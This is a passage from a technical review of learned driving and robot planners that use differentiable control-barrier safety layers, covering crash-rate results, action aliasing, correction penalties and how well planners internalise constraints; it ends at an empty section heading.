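Here Δs is the distance to the obstacle along the road, y is the car's offset from the lane centre, and y_obs is the obstacle's offset. Two further barriers keep the car within a set distance of the lane centre. The disc's centre is shifted from the obstacle's centre, away from the car's path, so that the disc can be large and smooth without blocking the road.

| Planner in VISTA | Crash rate | Minimum clearance |
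|---|---|---|
| Without the safety layer | 0.53 | 0.43 m |
| With the layer, state estimated from the camera | 0.28 | 0.55 m |
| With the layer, true obstacle states | 0.03 | 0.61 m |

The layer roughly halved the crash rate, and supplying correct states removed about nine tenths of the remaining crashes. Xiao and colleagues attribute the last 3% to a mismatch between the modelled and actual dynamics and to the gaps between control updates. In a separate test of 1,000 lane-following episodes, the car strayed more than 1 m from the lane centre much less often when the model had lane barriers.

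The study never states whether "without the safety layer" means a second network trained with no layer or the trained BarrierNet with its layer removed. It refers to "two models" and "different learning systems", which suggests separate training. But two other passages suggest the layer was removed. The description of the real-car tests calls the path of the model without the layer the "reference control", the study's term for BarrierNet's own proposal. The study also explains the difference between the two sets of simulated paths as the layer correcting an unsafe reference control.

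The meaning of the 0.53 crash rate in the first row depends on how the network was trained. If it was trained separately, 0.53 is the crash rate of an ordinary imitation learner. But if it is a BarrierNet with its layer removed, 0.53 is the crash rate of the planner's proposals after joint training, which means the planner learned little about avoiding parked cars. The experiment can support the claim that the layer makes the car safer, but it doesn't show what the planner learned.

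The experiments also included drives in a full-size Lexus on a snow-covered rural test site. Most of the obstacles were virtual, added with augmented reality, and testing against a real parked car was minimal. Without the lane barriers, the car was more likely to leave the road in sharp turns. In one obstacle test, the car avoided the obstacle with and without the layer, but the layer added clearance. In another, the car got past only with the layer. These were individual drives on an icy track, so they show that the system runs on a real car but don't provide a crash rate.

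### Errors in the estimated state

The layer enforces the constraint for the estimated state it receives. If the network overestimates the gap to the stopped car by 2 m, every speed cap is 2γ m/s too high, and the car comes to rest 3 m from the obstacle instead of 5 m. A constant overestimate of more than 5 m causes a collision, even though the estimated state satisfies the constraint at every step.

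Sideways errors can be worse. Suppose the car is in the lane centre and an obstacle is 1 m to its left. Moving right increases h, so the layer pushes the car right. If the network places the obstacle 1 m to the right instead, the layer pushes the car left, towards the real obstacle. Xiao and colleagues sorted their simulated runs by estimation error and found that crashes generally became more common as the error grew. The rise was steepest for y_obs, which they also attribute to large errors usually placing the obstacle on the wrong side.

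Joint training can also distort the estimated gap, d. Suppose d is correct at 25 m and the gain γ is 0.5, so the cap γ(d − 5) limits the executed speed to 10 m/s. If the expert drove at 12 m/s, the loss gradient is −2 with respect to the executed speed and −1 with respect to d, so training increases d. The executed speed matches the expert's when d reaches 29 m, but the real gap is still 25 m. The 2022 study also trains the state estimates against their true values, which opposes this drift.

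In the released code, Xiao and colleagues use a separate network, with its own saved weights, to estimate the state. If that network is missing, the program uses the true states from VISTA. Running it that way tests the layer under the conditions that produced the 0.03 crash rate rather than those that produced the 0.28 rate.

In *Towards Safety Assured End-To-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing*, Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2023) also paired a learned controller with a learned state estimator, and trained the two together. A barrier uses the predicted state to keep a racing car between the lane boundaries, so it depends on the prediction as much as BarrierNet's does. They tested the system in the CARLA simulator and on a one-tenth-scale car, and found that the explicit safety controller helped it learn the task in fewer iterations.

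### How the 2022 planner was supervised

The training loss in the driving study had eight terms. Two compared the executed acceleration and steering rate with the expert's, and four covered the state estimates. The other two, which matter a great deal for what the planner could learn, compared the expert's speed and steering angle with the network's values from before the safety layer acted.

In the stopped-car example, a proposal of 15 m/s above a 10 m/s cap gets no gradient through the layer. A direct loss of ½(15 − 12)² has a gradient of 3 with respect to the proposal and pulls it down toward the expert's 12 m/s. This loss trains the planner without going through the QP, and its targets are mostly safe because the expert avoids obstacles. If a BarrierNet planner's proposals turn out to be safe, the reason may be this loss rather than training through the layer.

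The proposal is supervised only indirectly, because it is the rate of change of the supervised quantities. If the network computes that rate between frames of a 30-per-second camera, a 0.1 m/s change in the speed error from one frame to the next adds 3 m/s² to the proposed acceleration. Xiao and colleagues bound these derivatives to stabilise learning. In the ABNet paper, Xiao and colleagues suggest a loss on the proposed controls themselves to improve training.

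Xiao and colleagues observed that, even after joint training with direct supervision, the executed controls tended to differ from the proposed ones when the car was close to an obstacle. They took this as a sign that the safety guarantee was working, and wrote that avoiding the deviation would require better proposals and better barrier parameters.

During training, the barrier constraints can easily conflict with the control limits, so Xiao and colleagues relaxed or removed the limits until testing. They required the expert's controls to satisfy both the safety constraints and the limits, and expected a network that had converged on those controls to produce solvable QPs.

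They acknowledge that this expectation can fail on inputs unlike the training data, and they point to a further barrier that would enforce feasibility. During training, the layer could also correct a bad proposal with braking that no car can deliver. For example, a planner could be trained to rely on a correction of 9 m/s² when only 6 m/s² is available at test. For a related reason, Wang and colleagues train their path planner with penalties first. They say that hard constraints on an untrained network typically make the solver oscillate and the gradients unstable.

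### The braking that a higher gain demands

A car that follows the cap v = γ(d − 5) must brake at γ²(d − 5), which comes from differentiating the cap. At a gap of 25 m, this is 5 m/s² for a gain γ of 0.5 and 7.2 m/s² for a gain of 0.6. In the imitation example, training raised the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 to match the expert's speed. That 20% increase raised the required braking by 44%, to more than a wet road may allow.

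Suppose the wet road limits braking to 5 m/s². The car is 20 m from the safety margin and 25 m from the obstacle.

| Gain | Speed allowed at a 25 m gap | Braking needed to follow the cap | Distance to stop at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 10 m |
| 0.6 | 12 m/s | 7.2 m/s² | 14.4 m |
| 0.75 | 15 m/s | 11.25 m/s² | 22.5 m |
| 1 | 20 m/s | 20 m/s² | 40 m |

At 0.6 the barrier inequality fails, but a car braking as hard as it can still stops well outside the margin. This is possible because the cap requires the hardest braking at the start, while steady braking from the same speed needs only half that initial rate. At 0.75 the car stops 2.5 m inside the margin, and at 1 it hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The guarantee is therefore lost at a lower value than the one at which a crash becomes unavoidable, and between those values the outcome depends on what the system does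 when the QP has no solution.

With acceleration as the control, the second gain, p₂, determines how late the car starts braking to stay under the cap. Suppose a car approaches from far away at 15 m/s with p₁ = 0.5. If p₂ is also 0.5, the layer starts to brake at a gap of 65 m and never needs more than 2.8 m/s². If p₂ is 2, it starts at 42.5 m and needs up to 4.7 m/s². The gentler braking is possible only if the camera detects the obstacle from 65 m away. If the obstacle comes into view at 35 m, the car is already at the cap and needs to brake at 7.5 m/s², whatever the value of p₂.

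At that moment a higher p₁ can help. With both gains at 0.75, the required braking at 35 m is 5.6 m/s² and falls from there, which is within the brakes' limit of 6 m/s². *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) uses this flexibility by having its QP choose the gains along with the control, instead of fixing them beforehand. The method is for robot tasks with timed goals rather than driving. On a road it would have to balance two risks, because a higher gain can help a car that has seen an obstacle late but also lets a car that has seen it early drive faster.

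An observation-dependent gain can in principle solve the wet-road problem, because the network can lower the gain when the image shows rain or snow. To learn this, the network needs training examples in which the expert drove more cautiously on slippery roads. The 2022 training data covered different weather, but the vehicle model that the study gives for both the expert and the layer has no term for tyre grip, which the car lost on ice at the real test site. Snow does not lengthen the stopping distance in that model, so nothing in it would make the expert brake earlier on snow or lead the network to learn a lower gain.

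### Later planners in the BarrierNet line

ABNet (2024) combines several BarrierNets, called heads, in one planner. Each head solves its own QP, and the executed control is a weighted average of their solutions, with learned weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. The average is safe because each head's control satisfies a linear inequality with the same coefficients on the control, and averaging these inequalities gives another barrier inequality, whose final gain is the same weighted average of the heads' final gains. This works only if all the heads use the same ψₘ₋₁, so they share every gain except the last. In its published version, ABNet stands for Adaptive explicit-Barrier Net.

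Xiao and colleagues tested ABNet in VISTA against a single BarrierNet and a plain network. The plain network crashed in 6% of runs and passed the obstacle in 94%. BarrierNet crashed in 3% but passed in only 33%, because it had learned to brake hard and stopped in front of the obstacle in most runs. ABNet learned to steer around the obstacle, with no crashes and a 100% pass rate. Xiao and colleagues attribute BarrierNet's crashes to badly learned barrier parameters, which made violations between control updates worse, so BarrierNet had in effect learned strictness settings under which the safety guarantee no longer held.

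PoSafeNet (2026) has the most informative recent comparison, and it changes how constraints combine. Suppose that avoiding an obstacle requires a steering rate of at least 2, in arbitrary units, and staying in the lane requires at most 1. A QP with both constraints has no solution. PoSafeNet instead applies the constraints one after another, each with a closed-form projection, and puts the most important last. Projecting onto the lane constraint gives a rate of at most 1, and projecting that onto the obstacle constraint raises it to 2, so the car leaves the lane and misses the obstacle. If the lane constraint comes last, the final rate is 1, and the car stays in the lane but hits the obstacle.

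In PoSafeNet, the designer specifies which constraints outrank others and may leave some unranked, such as the left and right lane boundaries. Several heads use different orders that respect this ranking, and training either learns a mixture of the heads or selects one. Training also learns a gain for each constraint, but that gain is the same in every state, so PoSafeNet lacks the observation-dependent strictness that BarrierNet introduced.

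Wong and colleagues trained all the planners by imitation on about 400,000 image-control pairs from a model predictive controller. They ran each planner 100 times in VISTA past two obstacles placed 0.1 to 1.5 m from the lane centre. The comparison includes DFBNet, an older design that trains a network through a QP with fixed barriers.

| Planner | Runs with a crash | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
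| Plain network | 85% | 2% |
| DFBNet, with lane constraints | 0% | 38% |
| BarrierNet, with lane constraints | 100% | 0% |
| BarrierNet, obstacle constraints only | 0% | 29% |
| ABNet, with lane constraints | 75% | 7% |
| ABNet, obstacle constraints only | 0% | 31% |
| PoSafeNet, mixture of orders | 0% | 20% |
| PoSafeNet, one selected order | 0% | 37% |
| PoSafeNet, lane keeping ranked above obstacles | 59% | 0% |

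BarrierNet crashed in every run with its lane constraints and in none without them. Reversing PoSafeNet's ranking raised its crash rate from 0 to 59%. In this test, then, the conflict between lane and obstacle constraints mattered far more than how strictly the network had learned to enforce either one. DFBNet, with fixed barriers, avoided every crash but spent over a third of the time outside the lane. The low out-of-lane figures for the planners that crashed are not evidence of good lane keeping, since a crash ends the run.

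PoSafeNet's mixture had the best combination of the two measures, but its safety is not proven for driving. The theorem requires that enforcing one unranked constraint never violates another, and Wong and colleagues note that this condition may not hold in the driving task. They describe the mixture's safety there as empirical.

A method's crash rate in one of these studies does not predict its rate in another. The plain network crashed in 6% of runs in the 2024 study and 85% in the 2026 study, though both studies used VISTA and share two authors. ABNet had no crashes in its own paper but crashed in 75% of runs in the 2026 study, where the lane constraints hindered it.

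## Why the planner may never learn from its corrected mistakes

In the stopped-car example, action aliasing gave the planner a zero gradient whether it proposed 15 m/s or 40 m/s. The planner may still learn to propose 10 m/s, depending on how the training algorithm handles the correction and what the designer adds to the objective.

### Many proposals, one executed control

Markgraf and colleagues define action aliasing for any convex set of allowed controls. (Convexity makes the nearest allowed control unique.) Let u_b be a point on the boundary of the set. A direction n is normal to the set at u_b if:

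nᵀ(u − u_b) ≤ 0 for every allowed control u

The layer maps every unsafe proposal of the form u_b + ζn, with ζ > 0, to u_b because u_b is the nearest allowed control. All proposals on this ray therefore lead to the same next state and reward, or to the same probabilities of each outcome if the environment is random.

Each point on a straight edge has one outward normal, so all proposals along that normal map to the same executed control. At a corner, the outward normals span the directions between those of the two edges, so a wedge of proposals maps to a single point.

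### Half a lesson for braking and steering

Let a car have two controls: u₁ is its acceleration, negative when it brakes, and u₂ is its steering towards an obstacle, negative when it steers away. Choose units in which the two count equally in the cost. A single constraint aᵀu ≤ b, where a has length one, allows half of the plane. If a proposal p violates the constraint, the nearest allowed control is:

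u = p − a(aᵀp − b)

The bracket is the distance by which the proposal oversteps the boundary. Differentiating with respect to p gives the Jacobian, which is the single-constraint case of the matrix J introduced earlier:

J = I − aaᵀ

For a = (0.8, 0.6), the rows of J are (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). The second row is −4/3 times the first, so J has rank one. With b = 0, the safety layer corrects the proposals (0.8, 0.6), (4, 3) and (8, 6) to (0, 0), and the car holds its speed and course.

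A loss gradient along a = (0.8, 0.6) would train the planner to brake and steer away, but the safety layer's Jacobian J reduces it to (0, 0). A gradient along the boundary, such as (−0.6, 0.8), passes through unchanged. The planner can therefore learn to trade braking against steering, but the gradient never trains it to do more of both.

Most gradients mix the two directions, and the resulting update can look wrong. If only harder braking would reduce the loss, the gradient is (1, 0), which J turns into (0.36, −0.48). Gradient descent then lowers the proposed acceleration and raises the proposed steering towards the obstacle. These two changes cancel in the constraint, since 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.6 × 0.48, so a proposal of (4, 3) moves parallel to the boundary and still oversteps it by 5.

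Weighting braking and steering unequally changes which proposals the safety layer maps to the same executed control. The gradient along *a*, the normal to the constraint boundary, still vanishes because the executed control can only move along that boundary.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) also derives the Jacobian for curved constraints. Curvature weakens even the gradient along the boundary, which is the part that survives projection. If the allowed set is a disc, roughly the shape of a tyre's combined limit on braking and cornering, and the proposal lies ten radii from the centre, only a tenth of that gradient passes back to the planner. According to *You Shall Pass* (2023), gradients can vanish in this way in convex optimisation layers in general. The directions in which the gradient vanishes depend on the number of active constraints,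 and training can activate more constraints by pulling the solution towards the boundary.

### When the best control lies inside the allowed set

Aliasing does not always make the car drive worse. The main example in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) is a building's heating system, which would save the most energy by switching off and leaving the occupants cold. The best allowed control is therefore on the boundary of the allowed set, and gradients that run along the boundary lead to it. A driving planner rewarded for speed is in the same position, because its best executed speed is the cap, which the layer already produces.

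If the best control lies inside the allowed set, the same gradients never move the planner to it. With a fixed gain and an expert at 8 m/s, a planner that proposes 15 m/s keeps driving at 10 m/s, although 8 m/s is allowed and better. In this case, aliasing makes the executed control worse as well as the proposal. Chen and colleagues point out that a constraint may be unnecessary if the best control usually satisfies it, and that training through the projection may then degrade performance.

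*End-to-End Learning for Stochastic Optimization* (2023) gives a two-dimensional example. The allowed set is a disc of radius 1, and the best point is halfway between its centre and its edge. Gradient descent from a point outside the disc circles it without ever entering. Each step runs along a tangent, so it ends slightly further out than it began.

How often the planner fails to learn from a correction depends on how many of its proposals are unsafe. In *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named the zero-gradient problem in this kind of reinforcement learning. They expect it to be worst early in training, when proposals are far from the allowed set. They measured it on a simulated bike-sharing system that distributes 150 bikes among five stations. The gradients on the proposals were close to zero for most of training, although those on the executed allocation were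 always nonzero, and the planner with the differentiable layer learned almost nothing.

### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

In a paper from September 2025, revised in 2026, Markgraf and colleagues compared reinforcement learning that treats the safety filter as part of the environment with reinforcement learning that builds it into the policy as a layer. Both versions use actor-critic algorithms, which train two networks. The actor is the planner, and the critic estimates how much future reward a state, or a control in that state, will bring. A deterministic actor learns by following the slope of the critic's estimate towards controls with a higher estimate.

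In the "safe environment" formalisation, the critic q(x, p) scores proposals, including unsafe ones, whereas the critic q(x, u) in the "safe policy" formalisation scores only executed controls. To update the actor's weights, the algorithm multiplies the critic's slope by J before passing it to the network.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value functions of the two formalisations coincide if the allowed set is convex and never empty in the states considered. In both, the planner proposes a control, the projection maps it to an allowed control, and the world returns a new state and a reward. The formalisations differ only in whether they treat the projection as part of the world or part of the planner. Any safe policy also has a counterpart in the filtered environment, because projecting an allowed control leaves it unchanged.

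The theorem compares only returns, so it doesn't limit what the planner can propose. If the best executed speed is 10 m/s, a planner that proposes 40 m/s is optimal in both formalisations as long as the safety layer reduces the speed to 10.

Training can still differ because the two algorithms follow different gradients. In a single-step example where the reward is the executed speed, a perfect critic in the filtered environment assigns a value of 8 to a proposal of 8 m/s and 10 to proposals of 10, 15 and 40 m/s. The critic's value is flat above the 10 m/s cap, so the actor's gradient is zero there too. Markgraf and colleagues call this a "flat-lining critic".

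Errors in a learned critic can help. A smooth network fitted to these values tends to round off the bend at 10, so some of the slope from the safe side extends past the cap. If the best speed is 8, this slope pulls a proposal of 11 back down, but if more speed always earns more reward, it pushes the proposal further up. In the safe-policy version, the zero gradient comes from J, which the algorithm computes exactly, so no error in the critic can remove it.

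For some algorithms the choice makes no difference. A stochastic planner samples its proposal from a probability distribution and raises the probability of samples that turn out better than expected. Gros and colleagues show that this update is correct with a projection if it uses the reward from the executed control and the probability of the sampled proposal. The executed control has no ordinary probability density at the boundary, because many samples land on the same point there. J does not appear in this update. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, if the critic scores only states, the two formalisations produce identical weights at every step.

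Sampling also gives the planner information about safe actions, but only when its average proposal is near the safety boundary. If the average proposal is 11 m/s and the standard deviation is 1 m/s, the planner samples a speed below the 10 m/s cap 16% of the time. If the average is 15 m/s, it does so about once in 3.5 million samples.

A third arrangement mixes the two formalisations and causes errors of its own. The critic is trained on executed controls, but the algorithm evaluates the critic's slope at the unsafe proposal, where the critic has no data, and leaves out J. Gros and colleagues show that the resulting policy gradient is generally biased. Lin and colleagues attribute slow learning in a smaller bike-sharing task with three stations to such inaccurate gradients.

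Kasaura, Miura and colleagues found that training the critic on the proposals did about as well as specialised methods on simulated robots (*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, 2023). Differentiable layers did not beat this baseline and could take much longer to run.

### Four tasks and two algorithms

Markgraf and colleagues ran their comparison on four simulated tasks, none of them driving. A pendulum and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to reach and hold a balanced position. A point robot had to find a short path to a goal past three obstacles. An energy system had to run a battery and a heat pump cheaply while keeping a building near a set temperature. In the two balancing tasks, the best control is often well inside the allowed set, while the point robot does best close to the obstacles.

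The experiments used TD3 to train deterministic planners and A2C to train stochastic ones, and tested three remedies for aliasing. The reward penalty subtracts w‖p − u‖² from the reward at every step, where p is the proposal, u is the executed control, and w is a weight. The distance loss adds the same quantity to the actor's loss. The penalty critic is a second critic that estimates the sum of future penalties for each proposal.

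The table gives TD3's mean returns, with the mean number of corrections per episode in brackets. Returns closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the results for whichever weight (0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2) had the best mean return.

| Training method | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Point robot | Energy system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the environment | −11.5 (0) | −49.4 (194) | −34.2 (84) | −16.1 (17) |
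| Layer in the policy | −10.5 (4) | −66.3 (200) | −51.3 (82) | −26.5 (23) |
| Filter with reward penalty | −13.2 (0) | −42.8 (46) | −32.7 (80) | −18.7 (3) |
| Layer with distance loss | −8.1 (1) | −49.3 (193) | −26.1 (44) | −13.6 (16) |
| Layer with penalty critic | −7.5 (17) | −44.3 (135) | −31.0 (43) | −12.6 (12) |

Without a remedy, the differentiable layer did clearly worse than the filter on every task except the pendulum, and several of its training runs never converged. In each task, at least one of its two versions with a remedy matched or beat the filter with a reward penalty in a statistical test. The remedies had an advantage because they were tried with four values of the weight, while the plain versions had only one attempt. Each method had seven training runs, and the returns varied widely, often with a standard deviation of 10 or more.

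The number of corrections does not track the return. On the quadrotor, the distance loss improved the layer's return by 17 points but reduced corrections only from 200 to 193 per episode. The count does not include the size of each correction, so the planner's proposals may have moved much closer to the boundary without crossing it.

For A2C, the plain filter and the plain layer gave identical results, as expected from the theorem. Penalties helped greatly on the two balancing tasks but slightly worsened the point robot's return, from −19.5 to −22.0 at the best penalty weight.

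Differentiating the projection made TD3 training 3.6 times slower for the point robot and about 12 times slower for the quadrotor and the energy system. All the tasks used a general-purpose optimisation library. The quadrotor and energy system constraints required one set to fit inside another, while the point robot's control only had to lie inside a given set. A driving layer's small quadratic program (QP) is closer to the point robot's problem, so its slowdown should be nearer 3.6 times than 12.

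### How a penalty restores the signal

J removes the gradient along a, but a penalty on the correction adds one back in that direction. For one linear constraint, the gradient of w‖p − u‖² with respect to the proposal is 2w(p − u), which is parallel to a. The layer corrects the proposal (4, 3) to (0, 0), so with w = 1 the gradient is (8, 6), and gradient descent moves the proposal straight towards the boundary. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the excess, which falls from 5 to 4 and then to 3.2. After ten updates it is 0.54.

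The distance loss's pull weakens as the proposal approaches the boundary and is zero there. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the loss can bring an unsafe proposal to the edge of the allowed set but not into its interior. Chen and colleagues, who proposed this loss for heating control, describe its gradient as pointing towards the interior. Both descriptions fit the formula. A large step, or an update for another training example, can move the proposal into the interior, where the ordinary gradient takes over. They recommend including the distance loss unless the designer knows that the constraints will always be active.

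A reward penalty can do more because it also counts future corrections. If a slightly slower approach now means fewer corrections later, the critic's gradient favours it even when the current proposal is already safe. However, the critic must learn the penalty's effect before it can pass a useful gradient to the actor. *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar, 2018) avoids this delay by putting a penalty directly in the actor's objective.

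Adding the penalty to the reward does not solve the problem for a planner trained through the layer, because the critic's gradient still has to pass through J. The penalty critic solves it by scoring the proposals and sending its gradient around the layer. This also accounts for future penalties, but it requires training a second critic. The penalty critic did better than the distance loss on the quadrotor and the energy system, and slightly better on the pendulum. The distance loss did better on the point robot, where the best controls are usually on the boundary.

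The reward penalty also had mixed results in Lin and colleagues' experiments. In the bike-sharing task with five stations, it did not change the return, and the proposals stayed far from the allowed set with or without it. In the task of routing traffic through a simulated communication network, it raised the average return from 1,514 to 9,010, but only some training runs benefited.

### What a finite penalty costs

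In principle, any positive weight on the correction penalty is enough to eliminate the need for corrections. A deterministic planner that can represent every mapping from states to controls could replace each proposal that needs correcting with the corrected control. It would collect the same reward and avoid the penalty, so the best planner under the penalised objective needs no corrections and loses no return.

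Real training falls short of this in two ways. The first is that something may keep pushing the proposal up. A critic with an erroneous upward slope above the cap will do so, as will weights that the planner shares with situations where driving faster is right. Against a constant push of strength s, a proposal in the stopped-car example settles at:

p = 10 + s/(2w)

With s = 2, this is 12 m/s for w = 0.5 and 10.5 m/s for w = 2. The bias shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero. Direct imitation causes the same problem. For example, training a driving network's output before the safety layer to match an expert at 12 m/s adds ½(p − 12)² to the loss. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the proposal then stays at 11 m/s.

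Randomness has the opposite effect, making the planner too cautious. Suppose a stochastic planner earns one point per m/s of executed speed and samples its proposals with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Samples above the 10 m/s cap are penalized, so the best average proposal is below the cap if the penalty weight w is large enough. It is about 9.8 m/s for w = 1 and 8.7 m/s for w = 10, although 10 m/s is safe.

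Markgraf and colleagues' results for TD3 include clear cases of this trade-off. In the pendulum task, a reward penalty with weight 2 eliminated corrections but worsened the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the energy system, a weight of 1 also eliminated them and worsened the return from −16.1 to −23.1. Since the ideal planner would lose no return, the loss must come from noise, critic errors or too few updates during training.

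A heavier penalty doesn't reliably reduce corrections. For the point robot with a filter, a weight of 2 raised the number of corrections from 84 to 97 per episode and lowered the return from −34.2 to −48.1. With A2C, weights of 1 and 2 led to 100 corrections in every test episode. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the trouble in this task to the difficulty of balancing performance against safety.

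### Penalising the violation instead

A designer can also penalise the amount by which the proposal violates the constraints. In the form that Pham and colleagues use for *OptLayer*, the penalty for inequality constraints is:

‖max(Gp − c, 0)‖

Each row of G has length one, so a constraint's units do not affect its weight. The formula can be computed without a solver. With a single constraint, it equals the distance from the proposal to the allowed set. With several, it counts every constraint the proposal violates, including any that the projected point satisfies with slack.

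This penalty grows linearly rather than quadratically, which changes the bias. It pulls on the stopped car's proposal as strongly at 11 m/s as at 40 m/s. The proposal settles at exactly 10 m/s if the weight w is greater than the push s, but never returns to that speed if w is smaller. The pull switches off abruptly at the boundary, so the proposal may jitter there. Like the quadratic version, this penalty makes a planner with random proposals keep some distance from the cap.

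### Training on both the proposal and its correction

*OptLayer* combines this penalty with a two-step update. The robot executes only corrected controls. The first step trains the planner on its own proposals, with the violation subtracted from the reward. The second trains it on the corrected controls with the full reward. An unsafe proposal therefore receives a lower reward than the control that replaced it. Neither step requires the gradient of the projection.

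Pham and colleagues tested this on a simulated industrial arm with six joints, which had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They trained each version for 7,000 episodes.

| Training method | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Layer, update on proposals | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Layer, update on corrected controls | never | – |
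| Layer, two-step update | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The arm never collided in any version with the layer, while the version without it did not effectively learn to avoid collisions. The two-step update needed about a third fewer episodes than the update on proposals alone. But the two methods differ in both the penalty and the second update, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects, so the first step might account for much of the gain.

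The update on corrected controls alone failed, although copying the correction seems the obvious way to teach the planner. Pham and colleagues believe that the corrected controls were initially too far from the planner's proposals. Their algorithm assumes that its training data come from the planner's own distribution, and the planner would rarely have sampled those controls.

Lin and colleagues avoid this assumption by treating the problem as regression. Their algorithm projects the proposal, moves the result part of the way towards the allowed control that lies furthest in the direction of the critic's gradient, and trains the planner to output that point. The target always lies in the allowed set and can lie in its interior, so the method can reach controls that the distance loss cannot. In a simulated running task with a limit on total power, the planner's own proposals violated the limit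 in 3% of steps. The average return was 6,513, compared with 3,065 for a reward penalty and 1,399 for a differentiable layer. The method still depends on an accurate critic and must solve a further optimisation problem for every training example.

### Replacing the nearest-point rule

The remaining option is to change the map from proposals to controls. Kasaura and colleagues point out that the executed control need not be the nearest allowed one, because a reinforcement learner can adjust its proposals to whatever map it has. The first of two alternatives they tested, α-projection, moves an unsafe proposal towards a central point of the allowed set until it reaches the boundary. With two or more controls, this can preserve gradients that the nearest-point rule removes, but all unsafe proposals on the same line from the centre still lead to the same executed control. For the stopped car,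 which has only one control, the two rules are identical.

The second, radial squashing, compresses every proposal smoothly towards the centre. If the allowed speeds run from 0 to 10 m/s, the executed speed is:

v = 5 + 5 tanh((p − 5)/5)

No two proposals now give the same speed. A proposal of 15 m/s becomes 9.8 m/s, and 7% of the gradient reaches the planner. For a proposal of 40 m/s, only about three millionths of the gradient does, which is too little to be useful. The map also changes safe proposals, turning 9 m/s into 8.3 m/s. In the robot benchmark, both alternatives performed competitively with existing methods and needed less computation.

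## What it means for a planner to internalise a constraint

The remedies for action aliasing are all meant to bring the planner's proposals into the allowed set. A planner has internalised a constraint if its proposals satisfy it without relying on the layer to correct them. "Internalised" can mean three different things, though, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

In the weakest sense, a planner has internalised a constraint if its proposals need no correction in the states it met in training. In a stronger sense, the planner stays safe when it drives without the safety layer and its own errors take it to new states. Yang and colleagues, who developed CBF-RL, use the word in this stronger sense. It can also mean that the planner has learned the rule itself, so that its proposals change when the designer changes the gain.

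### Compliance on training states

The natural measure of compliance is the size of the correction, ‖p − u‖, where p is the proposal and u is the executed control. One can report its average over recorded states, its maximum, and the share of states where it is nonzero. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained quadrotor controllers behind a safety filter that plans ahead. They point out that a correction reveals an unsafe proposal before the drone violates any constraint, and that its size indicates how unsafe the proposal was.

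The size of the correction depends on the layer as well as the planner. At a gap of 25 m, a proposal of 15 m/s needs a correction of 5 m/s if the layer's gain is 0.5 and none if it is 0.75. A planner that keeps the car parked also needs no correction, even though it doesn't do the task. It is therefore fair to compare corrections only between planners that use the same layer and do the task about equally well.

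A planner can need no correction on any training state and still be unsafe. Suppose the planner commands acceleration and both gains of the high-order barrier are 0.5. In every training example, the car follows the speed cap exactly, so at a gap d of 25 m it is travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s². The correct braking in these examples is always 0.25(d − 5), so a planner that has learned this formula can match them all while ignoring its own speed.

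Now a downhill stretch brings the car to the 25 m gap at 11 m/s. The barrier requires braking at 6 m/s², but the planner still proposes 5 m/s². With the layer, the car brakes at 6 m/s² and drifts back towards the path it was trained on. Without the layer, its excess over the speed cap doubles every 1.4 seconds, and it crosses the 5 m margin at 4.6 m/s.

### Driving alone

One can test whether a planner depends on its safety layer by running it with and without the layer from the same starting states and counting constraint violations. Task success is a poor substitute for this count. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a real robot arm completed about 80% of its tasks whether its safety filter was on or off, but with the filter off, it was in an unsafe state 56% of the time and violated a constraint in every run.

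The safety record with the filter on is a poor guide to whether the planner has internalised the constraint. *Guardian* (2025) reports a reinforcement learner whose task performance collapsed midway through training, while the shield around it kept the time to the first violation high. Evaluation therefore has to include runs without the filter, and the difference can be large. A navigation planner that Yang and colleagues trained behind a filter succeeded in 98.8% of tests with it and 38.7% without it.

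In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) trained networks to imitate a fast but often unsafe expert. Their method alternates one imitation step with a block of steps that pull the network's proposals towards the nearest allowed controls. They proved that, under certain conditions, the proposals on the training states converge to the allowed set. The proof does not cover other states, so they also had the trained networks drive a simulated racing car with no filter.

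| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 26% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with a safety filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Network imitating the expert | 15% | 5.144 s |
| Network imitating the filtered expert | 7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with a violation penalty, at its best weight | 6% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1% | 5.139 s |

The network that imitated the filtered expert was trained only on safe controls, yet it violated the constraints in 7% of episodes. A network rarely fits its examples exactly. When the safe control lies on the boundary of the allowed set, a small error that falls outside the set is a violation, and the imitation loss penalises it no more than an error of the same size in the safe direction.

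The alternating method did much better, although the conditions of the proof didn't hold in the racing task. Cao and Borrelli traced the improvement to the training data. The network drove during training and the expert labelled the states it reached, so a safer network collected different examples. They trained a new network by plain imitation on the final data from a run with seven safety steps per imitation step. That network had violations in 4% of episodes, compared with 31% for one trained on data from a plain imitation run.

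A safety layer may not teach a planner to drive without it, because while the layer is on during training, it keeps the car away from states in which an unaided planner would have to recover. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues narrow the range of states further by starting episodes only where their filter can find a safe trajectory. This makes training more efficient, but the planner never practises from the excluded states.

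### Following a changed gain

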